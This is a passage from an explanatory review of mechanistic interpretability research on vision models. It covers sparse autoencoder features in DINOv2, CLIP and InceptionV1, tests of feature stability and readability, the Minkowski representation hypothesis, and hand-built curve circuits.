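*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that dictionary directions resemble activations the model actually produces. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, if the only recorded activations were (4, 0) and (0, 2), their midpoint (2, 1) could be a dictionary entry, but (−1, 3) could not.

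The archetypal SAE averages 32,000 cluster centres, because averaging the more than 250 million patch activations that DINOv2 produces for ImageNet would be impractical. These centres miss the most extreme activations, so a relaxed version allows small deviations from the averages. On DINOv2, the relaxed version reconstructed 89.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.5% for an ordinary TopK SAE, and its dictionaries differed much less between training runs.

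### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on five early layers of InceptionV1. Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units. Most positions in a photograph show background and barely activate these layers, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

The curve detectors made a good test because researchers already knew a lot about them. Gorton measured how features and units responded to drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at orientations for which there was no unit. The family of curve units is therefore less complete than it had seemed, and the network represents the missing orientations with combinations of units.

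SAEs also split up units that had been hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues could not categorise one unit in an early layer, but the SAE split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex line patterns. Another unit responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and its SAE features include a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur. Gorton checked features against photographs sampled from ten bands between zero and the maximum activation, which avoids judging a feature only by its strongest examples.

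In a less clear case, a unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations split into the two expected single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the SAE had failed and trained two more with higher L1 penalties. In these, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the single-curve features' maximum activations rose.

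The penalty may explain the shift. When both curves are present, one combined feature needs less total strength than two separate ones (about 1.4 instead of 2, if the two directions are at right angles). When only one curve is present, the separate feature incurs a smaller penalty. The shift would therefore make sense if the two curves mostly appear in different places. It also shows that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives selected examples without a systematic count.

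### What different tasks read from DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), is probably the most detailed SAE study of a modern vision model. They trained an archetypal SAE with BatchTopK on a version of DINOv2 that represents each token with 768 units. The dictionary has 32,000 features, with an average of eight active per token, and reconstructs more than 88% of the variance.

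DINOv2 does not name objects or estimate distances by itself. Users train a linear probe on its activations for each task, and this makes it possible to calculate how much each feature contributes. If a probe for "rabbit" has the direction *w*, its output is *w* · *h*, apart from a constant. Replacing *h* with the SAE's reconstruction gives

*w* · *h* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>(φ<sub>1</sub> · *w*) + *a*<sub>2</sub>(φ<sub>2</sub> · *w*) + …

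The importance of a feature is its average strength across the dataset multiplied by φ · *w*, which measures how well its direction lines up with the probe. A feature active at strength 4 on 5% of the patches has an average strength of 0.2. If φ · *w* is 0.5, its importance is 0.1. A second feature with a higher φ · *w* of 0.9 but an average strength of only 0.05 has an importance of 0.045. Because the probe is linear, removing the first feature from the reconstruction lowers the probe's average output by exactly 0.1. These scores measure how much each feature contributes to a probe's output, not how DINOv2's own layers use it.

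Fel and colleagues compared classification, segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object or region) and depth estimation, and found that the three tasks use largely different features. Classification uses a broader range than the other two, perhaps only because its probe has to distinguish a thousand categories.

For several categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three classification features include a type that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". It is active on patches all over the picture except those showing the animal, but its activation depends mostly on the animal being visible. Fel and colleagues found this by hiding random parts of the picture 8,000 times and calculating the feature's average activation when each location was visible. The animal's location mattered most, and the feature disappeared when the animal was hidden. A heat map of the feature would not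 show this dependence and would suggest that the probe recognises rabbits by their background.

Fel and colleagues interpret this as a form of negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not in this patch. The masking test shows that the feature depends on the animal, but not that DINOv2 performs anything like a logical operation, since attention could also have spread information about the animal to the surrounding patches for other reasons. In either case, something in one part of the picture can activate a feature in another part.

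The segmentation features are easier to interpret. The 50 most important ones all activate along the outlines of objects, such as animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines.

Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important features for depth and measured how they respond to five changes to the image: a local median filter that removes shadows, an overall blur, a high-pass filter that emphasises geometric patterns, a soft edge enhancement, and a warp that distorts perspective. The features fell into three main groups.

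| Depth cue | Most sensitive to | What the features respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Warping, high-pass filtering | Converging lines and vanishing points |
| Shadow | Median filtering | Soft changes in light and cast shadows |
| Change in detail | Blur, median filtering | Transitions between sharp and smooth areas |

The third group resembles the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Many depth features respond to more than one cue, so the groups overlap. Still, they show which properties of the picture the model's information about distance comes from. A linear probe for depth, like the one Sanghavi trained on another transformer, shows only that a model contains such information. DINOv2 learned these cues without any depth measurements.

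Hundreds of features in the dictionary are active only on DINOv2's register tokens and seem to represent properties such as lighting or motion blur rather than parts of the picture. Three others are active across the entire dataset and mark whether a patch is on the left, right or bottom. These three are one of several reasons Fel and colleagues doubt that sparse directions fully describe DINOv2's activations.

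### Local and whole-image features in CLIP

A feature labelled "dog" could respond to a whole dog or only to fur. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tried to separate such cases in CLIP without relying on labels. They took two crops of the same picture, one shifted one patch right and down from the other. Apart from a thin border, the crops contain identical patches, but each patch has a different position and slightly different surroundings in the two crops. A feature that responds to local content should stay on the same patches, while one that depends on the whole picture may move.

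Their score measures how far a feature's activation must move across the shared patches to turn one activation map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the grid. In CLIP-B/16, the smallest model tested, the shared grid has 13 × 13 patches and a diagonal of about 18.4. If all of a feature's activation moves three patches sideways and four down, the distance is 5 and the score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. Ro and colleagues averaged the score over the five pictures that activate each feature most. They set the boundary for this model at 0.14, where the main peak of low scores ends. This boundary separated 17,329 local features from 7,247 whole-image ones.

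The whole-image features are active mainly on a few background patches with unusually large activations. According to earlier work, transformers collect information about the entire picture in these patches. To measure what each group of features contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted it from the activations and trained new linear probes on the remainder. The table gives the results for the smallest model and a larger one that takes higher-resolution images. The segmentation score is the average percentage overlap between predicted and true areas.

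| Features removed | ImageNet accuracy, CLIP-B/16 | Segmentation, CLIP-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy, CLIP-L/14-336px | Segmentation, CLIP-L/14-336px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 25.9 | 80.7% | 24.9 |
| Whole-image | 75.5% | 26.0 | 82.1% | 24.0 |
| Local | 64.9% | 11.7 | 82.9% | 15.5 |

Segmentation needs the local features. The classification results are harder to explain, because in the larger model removing *either* group improves accuracy. Ro and colleagues suggest that a linear probe can use each group more easily when the other is removed. Because a new probe was trained each time, the experiment measures what information remains accessible, not what CLIP itself relies on. The name "whole-image" is also somewhat too strong, because the measurement only detects whether a feature moves when its surroundings change. Some features in this group are active on pictures with little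 in common.

Looking at the most active patches also fails to distinguish two features that are active in the same place, such as one for the presence of a bird's markings and one for their density. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) therefore change a feature's strength and use a decoder to turn the altered patch activations back into an image. To multiply a feature's strength *a* by γ, they add (γ − 1)*a*φ to the original activation, where φ is the feature's direction. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

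Gu and colleagues tested how informative these pictures are on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, learns from images and text. They gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and had it predict which of two similar photographs would activate the feature more. For DINOv3 and a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3% with images that strongly activate the feature and 68.2% when the altered pictures were added. Adding images that barely activate the feature instead raised accuracy to 73.0%, and using all three kinds gave 74.8%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, adding the altered pictures to the other two kinds lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. The method seems most useful for subtle differences between similar things.

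The same study connects features of the CLS token, which summarises the image, to features of individual patches. It uses gradients to find the patch features that are both active and influential for a given CLS feature. Changing a small set of these patch features changes the CLS feature fairly predictably.

### Training a model to be sparse

An SAE describes a finished model only approximately, so some information is lost. For a small CLIP model, replacing the activations with a published SAE's reconstruction lowered average accuracy on six classification benchmarks from 57.5% to 56.6%. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) report this comparison in *Sparse CLIP*. Rather than training an SAE afterwards, they made CLIP's output sparse during training.

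The method makes only two changes to CLIP. It adds a ReLU after the final layer and makes that layer's output 72 times as wide, increasing it from 768 entries to 55,296. It uses no decoder or reconstruction loss. The ReLU leads to sparsity because CLIP's training pushes the vectors of unrelated pictures and texts apart. Without negative entries, two vectors are at right angles only if they share no active features, and the easiest way to avoid overlap is to have few active features.

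In small trial runs, the wider output improved accuracy only when used with the ReLU. An L1 penalty or TopK worked less well than the ReLU, probably because both forced the code to be sparse before the model had learned much.

Qin and colleagues then trained two large models on 2.2 billion pairs of images and texts. In the less sparse one, about 365 entries (0.66%) are active for a typical input. Its average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. It did slightly worse on ImageNet itself (77.1% against 78.0%) and at finding the right picture for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. The wider layer also adds 14% more parameters to the image network, so the gains may not come from sparsity.

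Earlier SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP found mostly features that respond to either pictures or words, but most features in the sparse model respond to both. Qin and colleagues could therefore name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text network and seeing which ones activated it most. One feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. Another responds only to David Beckham. These results describe the sparse model, but an ordinary CLIP model may organise information differently.

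### How features form during training

Most SAE studies examine a model only after training has finished. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed a small 12-layer ViT through 300 passes over ImageNet. At many points during training, they trained a separate SAE on the CLS token of each layer.

Recognising the same feature in two different SAEs is difficult. Järve and colleagues compared how features rank the same test images. They calculated one correlation by applying the original SAE to the other layer or stage and another by finding the best match in the SAE trained there, then used the higher of the two. This method detects features that have changed direction, but a feature that an SAE misses can appear to have disappeared from the model.

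Features often moved between layers, mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers. Where this movement was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Few features moved towards deeper layers, never more than about 4% at any layer and stage of training. The deeper layers stabilized first, and the early layers never became as stable.

Features also became more specialised. After the first pass through the data, 70 of the 825 features that Järve and colleagues classified responded mainly to a single ImageNet category. After the last pass, 461 of 1,406 did. The final share might have been higher with larger dictionaries, because each SAE had only 960 features for 1,000 categories. The study covers one small architecture with supervised training, so DINOv2 or CLIP may develop differently.

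Sparse CLIP makes such changes easier to follow because each feature keeps the same position in the output throughout training, so features don't need to be matched between checkpoints. Qin and colleagues examined the model after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of its training. At 1%, most features already responded to both images and words, but what they responded to could still change a lot. One feature first responded to red fruit and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to both dog roses and their hips. Another went from footballers in general to Lionel Messi. The Beckham feature first responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling. Qin and colleagues leave open whether such jumps reflect what the model is learning or just noise in the training.

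## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders real?

An SAE produces a dictionary from any set of activations, so a readable dictionary does not show that its features belong to the vision model. They might depend on the SAE's random starting weights or on settings the researcher chose. Researchers have tested whether features reappear when they retrain the SAE and whether the same features occur in other models. They have also tested whether a feature's description predicts when the feature is active, and whether activations are sums of a few directions, as SAEs assume.

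### Retraining the same SAE

To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair each feature in one with exactly one feature in the other, choosing the pairs so that their directions are as similar as possible overall. The *stability* score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Fel and colleagues used this score when they introduced the archetypal SAE, which keeps its directions close to averages of real activations. They trained several kinds of SAE on DINOv2 four times each, changing only the random seed. The TopK SAE scored 0.54, an SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.71, and the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.93. Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean that about half the features reappear in a rerun and unrelated ones replace the rest. But the average would be the same if every feature were matched to one about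 60 degrees away, so the score alone does not show how many features reappear.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the high archetypal score comes from the starting point. All the archetypal runs began with the same cluster centres as their dictionary directions, so their dictionaries were identical before training. The TopK runs began from different random directions. Agreement between two runs is evidence that a feature is real only if the runs started with different dictionaries.

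Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on a small language model and measured the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from each direction in one run to the nearest direction in another. With random starts, the distance fell to about 0.17 for TopK but only to about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE. With the usual shared start, the archetypal distance was zero throughout training. The archetypal constraint did not help independent runs converge, and if anything it slowed them.

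Cosine similarity can also be misleading when activations are centred far from zero. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding an offset of (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The average cosine between the DINOv2 cluster centres fell from 0.30 to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. The archetypal paper reports standardising the activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code.

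The archetypal SAE may still be useful. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had a feature that was active only when that object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94% accuracy and TopK reached 81%. The test was easy because each dictionary had exactly as many features as there were kinds of object, between 9 and 20. The stability score of 0.93 is still not good evidence that the features are real, and the 32,000-feature dictionary of DINOv2 described above relies on the same method.

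Two features can also point in the same direction and still be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what features do. Li removed a feature found by one SAE, separately removed its partner from an SAE trained with another seed, and recorded how each removal changed the vision model's final output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

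Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over 500 photographs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, if the second removal changes the output in the same direction but only half as much, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes. Li trained five SAEs for each setting, sampled 128 features from each and tested them against all four other SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs. SigLIP is the predecessor of SigLIP 2.

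| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed, so even 12% is far above chance. Pairs needed similar directions to pass, but this wasn't enough. In layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching encoder and decoder directions failed. Few of the failures occurred because the second SAE had split a feature into several parts. When Li replaced the partner with the best weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, the number of passing pairs in layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345.

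The low figure for layer 6 may be partly due to the SAE, whose code was not very sparse. On average, 552 of its features were active on each token, compared with 76 for the SAEs in the last row. All of Li's SAEs were also trained on only 4,000 photographs, and larger training sets might give more consistent features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that removing an unstable feature, one that doesn't reappear in other SAEs, usually has little effect, and that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations. They also found that unstable features are not just noise. Suppose a model uses a whole plane, with no preferred directions in it. One SAE may describe the plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Their directions don't match, although both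 SAEs have found the same plane. Many of the unstable features responded to rare surface forms, a category that applies to text, so the results may differ for images.

### The same features in different models

If a feature reflects something useful about images, other models should learn it too. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that they found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, but called this claim deliberately speculative. Curves are a favourable case for this claim because nearly every vision task involves the outlines of objects.

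In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features by training one dictionary on three models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share 6,144 features. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes its activations and uses the code to reconstruct the activations of all three. A code from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others, though each model's own code worked best.

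Thasarathan and colleagues then measured how evenly each feature's activations were spread over the three models. The score is 1 if a feature is active equally often in all three and about 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third. The scores had peaks near both values, with more than 1,000 features at the top of the range. Since a feature could be active equally often in each model but on different inputs, they also counted how often it was active in all three on the same input. The share was 50% to 80% for the 100 or so most important features and fell steadily for less important ones.

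The link between sharing and importance is weaker evidence than it looks. Importance here depends on a feature's average strength, and frequently active features tend to have both a higher average strength and more joint activations. Training also rewards features that help reconstruct all three models' activations, so the method itself produces some of the sharing.

Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on each model alone. Only 38% of the features for the ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that joint training finds features that separate training misses. That may be true, but low overlap with a single SAE doesn't establish it, because ordinary SAEs that differ only in their random seed also differ in the features they find.

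The differences between models are at least as informative. Some features were active only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. This is consistent with the perspective cues that depth probes find in DINOv2. Shared features also differed between models. When Thasarathan and colleagues generated an image for each model to activate the same feature, simple patterns such as curves were much larger in the DINOv2 images.

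Researchers have also looked for features that vision and language models share. *SPARC* (2025) extends the shared dictionary to both kinds of model. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Kravets, Li and colleagues instead reused an SAE that others had trained on a language model's text activations and whose features already had labels. They connected a frozen vision model to the frozen language model with a trainable linear map. They added the text SAE's reconstruction error on the image tokens to the training loss, which pushed the map towards tokens made of text features.

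With this term, the most active text features matched the contents of the picture more than three times as often, on average. For objects that the text features identified correctly, the most active patch lay inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time when DINOv2 was the vision model, compared with 20% for CLIP. Kravets and colleagues could also remove an object from the language model's description of a scene by subtracting the object's direction from the patches showing it. This worked 35% better than the best method that used only vision features.

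These results show that a linear map can translate image activations into a language model's features, but not that the vision model already had the same features, because Kravets and colleagues trained the map to produce that match. Without the extra term, image tokens came to resemble text activations in the later layers of the language model Gemma, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Such alignment seems to arise on its own, as earlier work had suggested, but only in some models.

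### Does a description predict when a feature is active?

A feature can be stable and common to many models and still mean nothing to a person. Colin and colleagues tested readability with human participants, but this is too slow for thousands of features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automatic test from language models, the *autointerpretability score*. For each feature, it works as follows:

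1. Find the ten images with the highest average activation, and cut each into a 4 × 4 grid.
2. Have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Give a language model the captions from five of the images, together with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give the language model this description and the captions from the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every square.
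5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a feature responds only to dogs' ears, and its activations in four squares showing grass, sky, a dog's body and a dog's ears are 0, 0, 0 and 10. If the description is "dog", the language model might predict 0, 0, 10 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.58. If the description is "dog's ears", the model could predict all four correctly and score 1. The test therefore penalises descriptions that are too broad, which people often fail to notice when they look at the most active images.

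Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with 16 people on two features. The model's scores and the people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 across the survey images, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model scored higher than the people on both features, with 0.88 against 0.63 on the one that responds to water. When the researchers randomly shuffled the captions, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the squares show.

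They then trained SAEs on all 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three vision models and three datasets. Every SAE reconstructed its activations well, explaining at least 89% of the variance, but average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction did not guarantee readable features. One TopK SAE explained 95% of the variance but had an average score of only 0.02.

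Two other standard measures are *coherence*, the largest similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, and the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Neither correlated strongly with the autointerpretability score, and the two readability scores did not correlate strongly with each other. In these SAEs, sparser codes came with more similar directions, the opposite of what the linear representation hypothesis would suggest.

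That last correlation comes mostly from differences between three SAE designs, so it is less general than it sounds. The share of active features was about 50% for the basic SAEs, 20% for TopK and 0.8% for a third design that picks features one at a time, and it hardly varied within a design. An SAE with half its features active is also a poor example of a sparse code. Low scores may also occur because the captioning model sees each square separately and can leave out the detail that activates the feature.

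Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used labelled images instead of generated descriptions. The images were bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each label, they looked for the feature whose activations best matched it, treating each feature as either on or off. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is twice the number of images with both the label and the feature, divided by the number with the label plus the number with the feature.

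Suppose 100 pictures have a label, and a feature is active on 60 pictures, 50 of them labelled. The F1 score is 100/160, or about 0.63. Klotz and colleagues also let up to three features represent a label together, counting the label as detected if any of them was active. If a second feature is active on 30 other pictures, 25 of them labelled, the score rises to 150/190, or about 0.79. These small groups consistently matched labels better than single features, which suggests that SAEs often split what people consider one concept across several features.

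Features that match a concept might still be responding to something that often appears with it, such as a bird's usual habitat. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, for example turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. A good group of features for "spotted breast" should switch on after the first edit, and the group for "plain breast" should switch off.

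They also tested whether the measures could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random numbers, as any measure of interpretability should. Both of their own tests gave clearly lower scores to the untrained SAE and the random numbers, with the response to edits falling almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score barely changed. Another common measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after encoding, rated the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. This makes the disagreement that Chiaburu and colleagues found less surprising, since at least one of their measures cannot reliably tell a trained SAE from an untrained one.

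The tests also show a drawback of large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP and the bird photographs, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more features that could match a label by chance. Moderate sizes gave the best balance for most designs, although the best size varied. Even the best SAEs matched the labels less well than linear probes trained directly on CLIP's activations, so the SAEs failed to capture some of the information in the activations as readable features. Like *Network Dissection*, the tests don't count a real feature if nobody has written a label for it.

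### Are features directions at all?

All these tests ask about particular dictionaries. SAEs also rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which may be wrong for some activations however well the SAE is trained. In its formal version, the sum Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*φ<sub>*i*</sub> that gives an activation with *d* units runs over a dictionary of *c* directions and meets three conditions:

- **Overcomplete:** there are many more directions than units, *c* ≫ *d*.
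- **Nearly perpendicular:** every direction has length one, and |φ<sub>*i*</sub> · φ<sub>*j*</sub>| ≤ ε for any two different directions, where ε is small.
- **Sparse:** at most *k* of the strengths *a<sub>i</sub>* are not zero, where *k* is much smaller than *c*.

The last two conditions matter most, because one can write any activation as such a sum if there are enough directions and no limit on how many are active. In the DINOv2 study that found the "Elsewhere" features, Fel and colleagues also examined whether their dictionary had the expected geometry.

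Some of the findings fit the hypothesis. Each direction is spread over many units, as expected under superposition, instead of lining up with one. Some pairs of features point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts or for vertical and horizontal lines. Taken literally, these pairs violate the second condition, since the absolute value of their dot product is close to 1. But an SAE's feature strengths cannot be negative, so it needs two features to describe the two ends of one axis. If each pair counts as a single direction with positive and negative strengths, it no longer violates the condition.

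Other findings fit the idea of a sparse code less well. The trained dictionary contains more groups of similar directions than a random set does, not fewer, and the features most important for a given task are especially similar. The three position features also do not fit, because they are always active.

However, the SAE could be producing the clusters. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that minimising reconstruction error favours placing many directions where activations vary most. The archetypal constraint may also contribute to the clustering, because averages of real activations share the offset that Brzozowski and Chung measured.

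The patches of a single picture provide evidence that does not depend on an SAE. When Fel and colleagues plotted the patches' activations along the few directions in which they vary most, the patches formed smooth, connected sheets that followed the outlines of objects. Position is an obvious explanation, since neighbouring patches have similar positions. But information about position shrinks to a two-dimensional plane in the last layers, and the sheets remained smooth after Fel and colleagues removed it. A sum of sparse features can vary smoothly, but nothing in the hypothesis explains why it should. (A circular code for the direction of motion, reported in video models, is another structure that one direction cannot describe.)

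#### Mixtures of archetypes

As an alternative, Fel and colleagues propose the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*, which replaces directions with *archetypes*. An archetype is a point in activation space, such as one that represents a typical rabbit. Archetypes come in groups, for instance one for animals, one for colours and one for textures. A token's activation is the sum of weighted averages of archetypes, with one average from each of a few groups. The weights in each average are non-negative and add up to one. The name comes from the Minkowski sum of two regions, which is the set of all points made by adding a point from one region to a point from the other.

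For example, suppose the animal group contains a rabbit at (4, 0) and a dog at (0, 4), and the depth group contains "near" at (1, 1) and "far" at (−1, 1). A token that is 75% rabbit and 25% dog gets (3, 1) from the animal group. If it is also halfway between near and far, it gets (0, 1) from the depth group, and its activation is the sum, (3, 2).

Attention produces sums of this kind. Because the softmax weights are positive and add up to one, each attention head's output lies in the region between its value vectors. The layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results, so each head acts as one group.

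This argument holds exactly for the attention step, but it does not cover the token's earlier activation or the MLP, which need not preserve the structure. The value vectors also change with every image, but a useful dictionary needs fixed archetypes. Fel and colleagues note that DINOv2's training could encourage fixed archetypes, because it compares images and hidden patches with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes.

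The two hypotheses differ on how far steering can go. One can keep adding "rabbit" if it is a direction, but only up to a maximum if it is an archetype. In the example, moving the animal part all the way to the rabbit changes the activation from (3, 2) to (4, 1), and no mixture is more rabbit-like than that. Adding seven times (1, 0) instead gives (10, 2), which no combination of these archetypes can produce. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering often stops working or backfires at high strengths. However, strong steering could also fail under either hypothesis because it produces activations unlike any in training, and they did not compare the two ways of steering in an experiment.

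They did test three other predictions on DINOv2's last layer, and they call the results preliminary:

- **Paths between tokens.** Straight lines between two tokens quickly moved away from real activations, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. The second result is almost guaranteed, because those paths run through real activations. The first doesn't clearly support the hypothesis either. A sum of such regions contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the lines should leave it only if tokens use different groups.
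- **Reconstruction from archetypes.** Weighted averages of about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens with less error than an SAE. This is striking, since an average can never leave the region between its archetypes. But the ten archetypes came from the image itself, while the SAE's dictionary had to serve all of ImageNet. The test also used a single group, so it didn't examine the sum of several groups that sets the hypothesis apart.
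- **Groups of archetypes.** The archetypes fell into clusters that tended to be active together, as one would expect if they came in groups. Other kinds of structure could produce such clusters too.

Even if the hypothesis is right, activations from one layer may not be enough to find the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments but also of two triangles, so you can't tell from the hexagon alone which shapes were added. Fel and colleagues therefore expect that researchers would also need the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers to work out how the model built the sum.

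## How do features combine to recognise an object?

A unit that detects dogs' heads gets its information from simpler units in earlier layers. In InceptionV1, researchers could read some of these circuits of connected units directly from the trained weights. Once researchers know what two units respond to, they can interpret the weight connecting them.

### Circuits in InceptionV1

According to *Curve Detectors*, InceptionV1 has curve units in four successive layers. The well-studied ones, which each respond to curves at one orientation, are in the third of these layers and get most of their input from smaller curve and line units. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier curve units excite a later one with the same orientation, through positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. The later unit therefore responds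 when small curves run in the right direction at each point along the arc. Earlier units with the opposite orientation inhibit it, also along the arc.

The inhibition probably cancels the earlier units' weak response to curves turned 180 degrees from the ones they detect. Suppose an earlier unit fires at 4 for its own curve and at 1 for the reversed one. At each of five points along the arc, a later unit gives the matching earlier unit a weight of 0.5 and the opposite one a weight of −0.5. The right curve gives 5 × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1) = 7.5. The reversed curve gives −7.5, which the ReLU cuts to zero. Without the inhibition, the reversed curve would give 2.5. The real units in the later layer don't show this weak response to reversed curves.

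The line units have a similar structure. A detector for horizontal lines gets positive input from units that detect a change of colour across the line, whatever the colours, and negative input from units that detect a change along it. In both circuits, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the unit, so understanding one curve detector largely explains all ten. The whole curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, but Rohin Shah, who summarised this research in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that such symmetries reduce the amount to be explained by a factor of about 50.

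In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building the circuit by hand. Without looking at the original weights, one of them wrote a small program to set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers of a second network. They then showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the handmade units responded much like the originals. This is strong evidence for the account, since a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working detector. But the handmade units don't respond as reliably as the originals when colours and textures vary, so the account explains how the network detects a curve's shape without explaining how it does so despite that variation. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights in the original circuit whose role they don't understand.

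In InceptionV1, a circuit for detecting dogs' heads spans four layers. The first three have separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each side inhibits the other. For example, if the evidence is 3 for a left-facing head and 1 for a right-facing one, and the inhibiting weight is −1, the next layer's values are 3 − 1 = 2 for left and zero for right, because 1 − 3 is negative and negative values are set to zero. The last layer combines the two sides into units that respond to a head facing either way. The units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side, so the circuit does more than check for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

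Editing the network supports this interpretation. In the slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks makes the network misclassify animals facing right. The slides don't include how often this happened. Some information about heads also bypasses the left and right units, so this circuit is not its only route.

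The weights show how the network builds its car detector from windows and wheels, but the next layer spreads the car signal over units that mainly detect dogs. A large weight from one of these "dog" units to a later unit could therefore carry information about dogs, cars or both, and one can't tell which from the weight alone. By the time of the 2020 talk, Olah's team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

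### Why transformers are harder

Vision transformers have the same problem with mixed units, as well as some new problems. A convolution uses fixed weights between positions, but a transformer recalculates for every picture how much one patch takes from another, so there is no fixed grid of weights to look at. A picture also has hundreds of patches, and any of them can exchange information with any other in every block. Each component then adds its result to the residual stream, where every later component can read it, so connections can skip layers.

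The final value of the residual stream is a sum, so it can also be split into the contributions of individual components. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) does this for CLIP. Apart from a rescaling at the end, CLIP's vector for a picture is the sum of what each MLP and each attention head added to the CLS token. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a block.) CLIP compares this vector with a caption's vector by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, so each head's contribution to the match can be calculated separately.

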